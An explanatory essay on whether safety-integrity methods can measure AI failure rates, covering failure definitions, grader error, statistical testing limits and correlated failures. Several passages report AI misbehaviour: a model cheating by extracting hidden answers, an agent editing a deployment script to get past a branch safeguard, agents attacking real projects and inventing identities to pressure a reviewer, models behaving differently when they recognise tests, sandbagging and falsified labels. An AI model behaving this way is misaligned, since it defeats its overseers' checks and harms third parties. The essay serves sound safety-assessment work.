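A large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, belongs in Class III for most of the jobs people want to give it, because engineers cannot check it the way they check the warehouse robot. For the robot, they can measure the true distance to a shelf and compare it with the network's answer, pixel by pixel. They can also list the conditions in which the robot will work and decide beforehand how much testing is enough.

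No such measurement exists for the agent on the night shift. Its message to the duty engineer might be accurate and polite but leave out the one gauge reading that mattered, and two reviewers could disagree about whether that was a failure. Its inputs include anything that a colleague, a supplier or an intruder might write. Training the model further to correct one behaviour can also change others that developers have already tested. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which nobody expects of a network that measures distances.

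Under TR 5469, developers choose the required properties for each application, so the same model could get a different class in a narrower job. Suppose its only job is to sort technicians' notes by whether they report a sticking valve. It has two possible answers, inspectors can check them against the valves, and the notes come from one plant. Class II would then be a reasonable claim if tests on enough notes supported the required risk reduction. Developers would still have to test the model on notes containing text that it might treat as an instruction.

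This supports classifying the model and its job together. A developer with a Class II assessment for sorting notes could not use it for running the pump, even though the model was identical.

The agent running the pump is only at usage level C, outside the safety function, but TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for Class III at that level either. Isolating the agent completely would move it to level D, but an agent that controls the pump can't be isolated from the pressure. The owner would have to show that the conventional safeguards keep the vessel safe however the agent runs the pump, without relying on any claim about how often the agent makes mistakes.

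## What counts as one failure of an AI system?

The owner of the pressure vessel can count the shut-off valve's failures because the specification states when the valve must close, a technician can see whether it did, and the plant's records give the number of demands. A failure rate for an AI system also needs a requirement that the system can breach, a way to detect the breach, and a denominator. The requirement has to be precise enough for two people to agree on what breaches it.

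### When is an action a breach?

A June 2026 measurement by the research organisation METR (2026) shows how much can depend on what counts as a failure. METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

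| How METR scores the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs, and METR does not consider any of them robust. A time horizon measures ability, not failures, but a failure rate also depends on the scoring rule. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and a factor of ten is enough to move a safety function from one SIL to the next.

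An AI system's failure rate depends on how severe a behaviour must be to count as a failure. OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour by severity, from 0 to 4. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had its newer model Astra redo the last step of each, and used a monitoring model to label the results. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 in 13.62 per cent of tasks, or about one in seven, and at severity 3 or above in 0.063 per cent, or about one in 1,600.

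Some individual cases are also debatable. In one severity-3 case, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception. The user might see this as following instructions, while whoever installed the safeguard would presumably see it as a breach.

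*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates the validity of a measure (whether it reflects what it is supposed to measure) from its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). The article is about companies' ratings of catastrophic risk, but the distinction also applies to counting AI failures. A monitor could label every edited deployment script the same way and still be wrong about what the staff had authorised.

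### How grader errors limit what can be measured

People can't read millions of replies, so developers use AI models as graders. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean replies that it correctly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship between the rate a grader reports and the true rate:

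p = s × θ + (1 − c) × (1 − θ)

Here p is the reported rate, θ is the true rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 replies, and a grader flags 90 per cent of failures but also 0.1 per cent of clean replies. In a million replies, the grader would correctly flag 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag about 1,000 clean replies. The reported failure rate would be about 1,090 per million, about 11 times the true rate. A model that never failed would still have a reported rate of about 1,000 per million.

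An analyst who knew the grader's error rates exactly could rearrange the formula to recover the true rate, a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

However, the grader's error rates also have to be measured. If it flagged 10 of 10,000 clean replies in a trial, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent, or about 500 to 1,800 false alarms in a million replies. That range is so wide that 90 genuine flags would not show whether a model fails once in 10,000 replies or never.

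The floor can be much higher. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2 per cent. If it matches a smaller share of pairs than that, the corrected estimate is negative, and the researchers set it to zero.

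Having people check every flag would remove most false alarms, but it would not find the failures the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a grader for AI agents that carry out transactions in conversation caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. The grader flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover a true rate from that. As a rough illustration, the paper suggests that if such a grader reported defects in 10 per cent of cases, the true share might be 29 to 56 per cent.

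The imaginary grader above overstates true rates below about 1 per cent, where false alarms outnumber misses, and understates higher rates, where misses outnumber false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that a grader may be less accurate on the riskiest and most widely seen content. In that case, correcting its results with error rates measured on a convenient sample would give the wrong figure. Published error bars may not account for these errors, since *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that existing methods for calculating them assume the grader's labels are true.

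### Published rates of undesired behaviour

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures for ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model and had a newer one write the next reply. Model graders labelled these replies, then labelled the newer model's real traffic after its release to check the predictions. The table shows how often the graders found six kinds of disallowed content in that traffic, per 100,000 replies.

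| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and exclude business customers, among others. Newer models did not have consistently lower rates. The lowest figure, 0.1 for extremism, can represent only one or two replies in a sample of this size, so a single grading error could have doubled it or reduced it to zero.

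The predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but some were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They designed their audit of about 700,000 replies to catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

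These rates divide failures by all replies, including replies to requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets, where harassment is very unlikely, whereas the low-demand SIL scale divides failures by demands alone. Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to the SIL scale because it uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. On those prompts, GPT-5.4 produced unsafe harassment content 21 per cent of the time, compared with 0.063 per cent of all replies.

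If these rates are read as probabilities of failure on demand, 0.063 per cent would fall in the SIL 3 band and 21 per cent would not reach SIL 1. Neither is the true probability, because the first counts far too many replies as demands and the second covers only prompts that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. An accurate figure would need a definition of requests that invite harassment and a representative sample of them.

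### Ten runs or nineteen actions?

Failures are harder to count when an AI agent takes many actions to complete one task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, on simulated networks but with access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve the code.

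| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

About 8 per cent of runs contained a failure, and there were about 16 failures per hundred runs. The first rate counts a run with one bad action the same as a run with six. The second counts creating a fake identity and using it as separate failures, although they may belong to one plan. AISI says that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from a single sustained effort by one agent, so an analyst might instead count only a handful of incidents. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

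None of these counts gives a rate for normal use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately allowed internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge. Few ordinary users ask for anything similar, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The runs are still good evidence that the behaviour is possible, which may matter more than the rate when a failure is severe.

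AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary. It later simulated the situation to test Astra, and OpenAI published the results. When the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The clearer requirement reduced the failure rate thirtyfold without any change to the model, so a published failure rate should include the exact instructions.

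### Per message, per user or per service

Engineers usually state the strictest integrity targets per hour, while AI developers usually publish rates per reply or per task. The conversion between them matters a great deal. Lohn (2020) shows in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that a system classifying ten images a second would need 99.999997 per cent accuracy to fail less than once in a thousand hours, a rate that aviation allows only for its less critical systems.

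Suppose an AI service has 1.2 billion weekly users who each send ten messages a week. The service receives 12 billion messages a week, or about 71 million an hour. If it must have less than one failure in 100 million hours, the ASIL D hardware target, the highest permitted failure rate per message is

10⁻⁸ / 71,000,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶

If the target applies to one person who sends 60 messages an hour, the limit is

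10⁻⁸ / 60 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰

The limit for the whole service is about 1.2 million times stricter. It would allow one failure in about 11,000 years, while the looser limit would allow about a hundred a year.

Car standards support the looser figure because the ASIL target applies to each vehicle. This seems reasonable when a failure mainly hurts the user, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. A failure that could kill many strangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, poses a societal risk, so it is better to measure the failure rate across the whole service.

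Even the looser limit is far below any rate developers have measured. The 0.003 per cent rate that the OpenAI audit could detect is about 170,000 times higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most of the published categories are much less serious than a car's steering failure and would justify a looser target.

Messages are also a poor unit for agents. Williams and colleagues point out that a typical agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as file edits or network requests, in a single task. An agent that worked all night on one instruction would add only one message to the denominator but have hundreds of chances to fail. The same agent would look much safer if its failure rate were measured per action rather than per task.

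### Systems that comply only while observed

Every count so far includes only observable failures, so the night-shift agent that behaved well only because staff read the logs would have a perfect record.

Graders have a similar difficulty when classifying a behaviour depends on intent. A model that deceives a user and a model that makes an honest mistake can write the same sentence, so OpenAI's graders often rely on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. In the coding simulation, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol on the same tasks. Astra may well have behaved better, but part of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer recognised. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model's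 reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags. That check can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is even harder to count. A weak piece of safety research breaks no obvious requirement, and a reader can't tell from the work alone whether the model could have done better. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

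Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence of alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in more than 40 per cent of samples at high reasoning settings.

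METR found Sol's cheating reassuring in one respect, because it was fairly open and OpenAI had detected and reported similar behaviour. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says traditional pre-release tests can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

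## How much testing would show that an AI system fails rarely enough?

Suppose an inspector simulates 100 dangerous pressure readings, and the vessel's shut-off valve closes every time. A valve that fails on one demand in 50 would pass this trial about 13 per cent of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence even for SIL 2. The inspector needs a way to calculate a limit on the failure rate from the number of clean tests.

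### The rule of three

If each test fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The inspector looks for the failure probability at which a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3 / n

If a valve passes n tests without a failure, an inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure probability is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95 per cent means that a valve worse than this limit would pass all n tests at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the valve has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

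| Level, low demand | Failure-free tests needed, from the loose end of the band to the strict end |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 to 300 |
| SIL 2 | 300 to 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 to 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 to 300,000 |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. An inspector who sees one failure while trying to show a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 would therefore need about 4,700 tests in all, with no more failures. The valve also has to fail less often than the target rate to have a good chance of passing. A valve that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure.

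For functions that work continuously, n is the number of hours. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, the inspector would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still take 34 years.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

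They also considered a shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because frequent bugs appear first, which leaves the rare ones. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the total testing time after 40 failures and fixes was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

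Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. A system with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to show that it meets their target, while one with a single input a month, tested in a tenth of a second, would need 16 days. The shut-off valve's program is more like the second system, because a real demand comes once every several years and a simulated one takes a moment.

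AI developers have a similar advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. OpenAI's simulation of deployment covered about 1.3 million conversations. If a behaviour never appeared in that many replies, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1 in 430,000. That is lower than SIL 4's 1 in 100,000, but the earlier per-user limit, based on the ASIL D hardware target, was 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per message. Showing that a model meets it would take about 18 billion replies without a failure, or roughly ten days of all traffic on the imaginary service with 1.2 billion users. Showing that it meets the limit for the whole service would take 34,000 years of that traffic.

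Faster computers have made large simulations cheaper for ordinary software too. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that the doubt then moves to whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the test's judge of right and wrong answers can be trusted. For a language model, the judge is usually another model, with the error rates described earlier. Littlewood and Strigini also say their 1993 paper set no fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although other writers commonly cite it for one, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How far testing can go depends on the system and the money available.

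Requirements for reactor protection systems have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the system at Sizewell B had to fail less than once in 10 million demands, and that the one for a reactor proposed for Britain around 2011 had to fail less than once in a billion.

### What evidence from before the tests can add

Nobody starts testing a valve in complete ignorance, and a Bayesian calculation lets the inspector include what is already known. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours:

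R = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

Here a and b describe the inspector's belief before the test. If the inspector has no prior knowledge, the probability becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing.

Now suppose that a is 1 and b is a million hours, so the inspector already thinks the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. A failure-free test of 1,000 hours raises b only to 1,001,000 hours, so almost all of the inspector's final confidence was there before the test.

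One source of prior belief is the developer's record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the inspector knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). An AI developer whose last ten models all met a target would therefore have a 1 in 12 chance of missing it with the next one, assuming the new model resembles the old ones.

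It is also hard to justify a full mathematical description of one's beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The inspector states a single belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, and the calculation arranges the rest in the least favourable way. If the target is 1 in 1,000, the worst arrangement puts the remaining 10 per cent just above the target, because a system that narrowly misses it is the hardest kind of bad system to catch. After n clean tests, confidence that the system meets the target is at least

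θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − T)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the rate it refers to, and T is the target. The table shows how many clean tests bring that confidence to 95 per cent.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed for a target of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | about 3,270 |
| 80 per cent | about 1,730 |
| 90 per cent | about 830 |

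Good prior evidence can therefore replace most of the testing needed at SIL 3. It cannot do the same for a target of one failure in a billion, because a million tests without a failure would multiply the odds that the system meets that target by at most 1.001.

The prior belief also needs evidence. The shut-off program may be short enough for reviewers to check every line. Littlewood and Strigini argue in their retrospective that careful development is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it fails at some particular low rate. Nobody can reasonably believe that a large language model has no faults, so an inspector would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the failure rates of earlier models.

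### Tests that don't resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that testers draw each test independently from the demands the system will face in use. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that this is rarely true of the image collections used to test computer vision. The people who build these collections typically choose categories and fill each one with pictures from search engines or volunteers, so sunny scenes and people posing for the camera tend to be too common. Classifiers have scored much worse on new test images even when researchers collected those images the same way as the originals.

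Goldman and Tsotsos also stress that the number of possible photographs is astronomically large. That alone isn't a problem, because a random sample of 3,000 gives nearly the same limit on the failure rate whether it comes from a million cases or from 10⁴⁰⁰. The difficulty is getting a random sample, which they think is possible in a few settings. For example, a hospital could collect every X-ray it took in a year, provided that the images did not change much from year to year. The sample would still not show how often the system fails at another hospital.

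Testing also has to cover many different prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change a model's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Ten thousand answers to ten prompts are therefore much weaker evidence of how often a model fails in real use than one answer to each of ten thousand prompts from real users.

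OpenAI's simulations come closer to random sampling because they start from real conversations. Even so, the rate of a behaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, so a sample from March may not represent the people who use the model in June. The comparison is uncertain because the system's instructions also changed in the same period.

### A system that keeps changing

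A failure-free test record applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the new version for a long time without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. A developer who ran 3 million test replies and then retrained the model to remove one fault would, strictly speaking, have to start counting again.

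Engineers in other fields get around this by changing one part at a time and testing the new part. But retraining can affect a model's behaviour anywhere, so developers can't test only the part they meant to change.

The previous model's record is still useful. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple guess that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no better overall than the guess, because many rates had barely changed. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half. The guess also can't be used for a new kind of misbehaviour, such as the false web searches that appeared with GPT-5.1.

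### When the model recognises the test

A valve responds the same way to a simulated demand as to a real one. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether an ability to tell the two apart matters for AI. They trained models, including OpenAI's o3, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested the models in 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments, chosen to differ from the training.

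The share of cases in which o3 acted covertly fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Taken at face value, that moves the model from below SIL 1 into the SIL 2 band. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test of alignment. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, and they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

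Tests are also easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The copies classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, often because of an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. They also classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but it doesn't show that the model behaves differently as a result. In the alignment tests, though, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 27 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use.

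Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99 per cent of them. Then only 30 of 3,000 clean tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10 per cent on its failure rate instead of 0.1 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind lowers this limit very slowly. Making the tests realistic helps much more, and in OpenAI's simulated conversations all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

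### Forecasting failures that the tests never show

A test normally records only whether a model's answer was harmful. To get more information from each test, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, estimates the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, which it calls the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 will almost always pass an ordinary test, but it is more likely to produce a harmful answer than one the model always refuses.

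The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01 per cent chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance. The natural logarithm of the probability has moved a quarter of the way to zero, from −9.2 to −6.9. If it moves a quarter of the remaining way with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 100,000 will have about a 2 per cent chance. A developer could forecast this from 1,000 prompts even if none of them had produced a harmful answer. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

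To test its method, Anthropic had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their versions before safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the prompts in the sample, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for Anthropic's method.

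Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller trial that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, but acknowledge that these choices may not reflect its behaviour in open-ended work.

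The longest forecast extended the data by a factor of about 1,000. Forecasting from a test to billions of real prompts would require the trend to hold much further. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption, and ordinary users who find new uses for it might too.

### Looking for rare failures on purpose

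Angell and colleagues, at New York University and Columbia University, estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They made an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, collected harmful answers from that version, and corrected for how much more likely it was than the original to give them. If 30 per cent of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is on average 3,000 times less likely to give each harmful answer, the original gives a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries.

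Statisticians call this importance sampling. It matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. But the researchers checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to test its accuracy for much rarer events.

The same experiments show that testing only one answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

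The unsafe version requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that uses only the model's answers. It finds the prompts with the most extreme answers, generates variations on them, and repeats the process with a higher threshold each time. If one prompt in ten passes the threshold at each of four stages, the probability of passing all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, although no stage had to find anything rarer than one in ten. The paper applies the method to excessively long answers in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gets estimates from as few as 200 prompts.

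Those prompts were random strings of word fragments, not real requests. The researchers call the results reference measures for comparing models and warn against treating them as rates in real use. The estimates also varied considerably with the method of generating the prompts.

Other researchers search directly for failures. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests ways of finding the most probable transcripts in which a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as swearing or switching language. Such searches can help developers understand a failure before release, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. Such a search could make a very safe model and a fairly unsafe one look equally bad.

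### Is there a number to calculate against?

In 2020, AI systems failed too often for any of these refinements to matter. Lohn compared the best image classifiers of the time with the SIL bands and found that they got more than one image in a hundred wrong, even when allowed five guesses. That error rate met only the lowest level when measured per use, and it was too high for any level when measured per hour, with many images to classify. Lohn concluded that AI's challenge was reliability rather than testing, since a few hundred images are enough to expose a system that fails that often.

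That has partly changed. Williams and colleagues found GPT-5.4's false web searches in only about 35 of every 100,000 replies, so evaluators now need large samples to measure such behaviour. That rate is per reply of any kind, so it can't fairly be compared with Lohn's.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that engineers have no specific probability to calculate against in alignment. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit makes sense because engineers have accident statistics, well-defined failures, and aircraft that behave the same way over time. Alignment has none of these, and no finite set of tests can cover the effectively unlimited inputs to a general-purpose model. Navaie would keep only the principle that more severe and irreversible failures require stronger evidence.

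For the worst failures, this is hard to dispute. If governments adopted Stuart Russell's looser limit of a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of extinction, then by the rule of three, showing that a system met it would take about 300 million years of operation without a failure. Testing can't provide that, and a failure during the test would mean extinction.

The objection is weaker for narrower claims. The rule of three does not require accident statistics, because zero failures in 3,000 representative tests puts an upper bound on the failure rate regardless of prior beliefs. It does require a definition of failure, a random sample of the real work, and a fixed version of the model, but some jobs meet all three conditions. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can justify reliability claims scientifically, but only at relatively modest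 levels.

To test the model that sorts technicians' notes by whether they report a sticking valve, inspectors could draw 3,000 notes at random from the plant's files, excluding any that the developers used in training, and check the model's answers against the valves. If it made no mistakes, the owner could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes wrong, which is the upper limit of the SIL 3 band. The claim would cover only notes like those in the sample, and the owner would have to test another 3,000 notes to renew it whenever the developer updated the model or the plant changed the way technicians write their reports.

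## What happens to the calculation when many copies fail together?

The owner of the pressure vessel might fit a second shut-off valve behind the first. If each valve independently fails on 1 demand in 100, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. Both will fail more often than that if their springs come from the same bad batch or dirt in the gas clogs both. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two kinds of shared failure, which can overlap. In a common-cause failure, one underlying problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, disables several parts. In a common-mode failure, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design.

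### The beta factor

Engineers allow for shared causes with the beta factor, β, which is the share of one channel's failures that disable the other channel too. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 100 and β at 10 per cent, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The valves fail together about once in 925 demands, more than ten times as often as if they were independent. Adding more valves would barely help, because the shared causes alone would still make all of them fail once in 1,000 demands.

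Two shut-off functions that each failed 2 times in 100 demands seemed earlier to be able to replace one SIL 3 function, because together they would fail 4 times in 10,000 if their failures were independent, and the limit was 5. With a β of 10 per cent, they fail together about 23 times in 10,000, which is only SIL 2. β would have to be about 0.5 per cent or less to stay within the limit.

IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β. Engineers score the design on matters such as whether the channels' cables run separately, whether the channels use different technologies, and whether the same person maintains both. The total score gives a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the electronics, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Even the best score for valves would leave the pair slightly over the limit, at about 6 failures in 10,000. The checklist covers only hardware, so it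 does not account for a programming mistake in both channels.

Under ISO 26262, whether carmakers may split an ASIL between two channels depends on an analysis of the design, not on a number. Engineers must look for common causes of failure and for cascading failures, in which the failure of one part brings down another. They check for shared power supplies, shared sensor readings, reused code and identical components, among other things.

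### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Some engineers hoped to solve the software problem by having separate programmers write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in a study published in 1986. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a missile-defence program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

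On average, each program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 125 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. A majority vote of three programs still failed about 19 times less often than a single program, but if failures had been independent, it would have failed several hundred times less often.

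Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed the voting method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues argued that the experiment had not followed the method's rules properly and that the programs had received too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only whether the failures were independent, and that the experiments cited against them had not tested this. Their reply seems right, though the size of the effect for professional programmers remained unknown.

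In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why programs written by people who never meet might still fail together. Suppose 99 per cent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, while each program fails on a tenth of the remaining 1 per cent. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million. They actually fail together on 1 in 10,000, because both fail only on the hard inputs.

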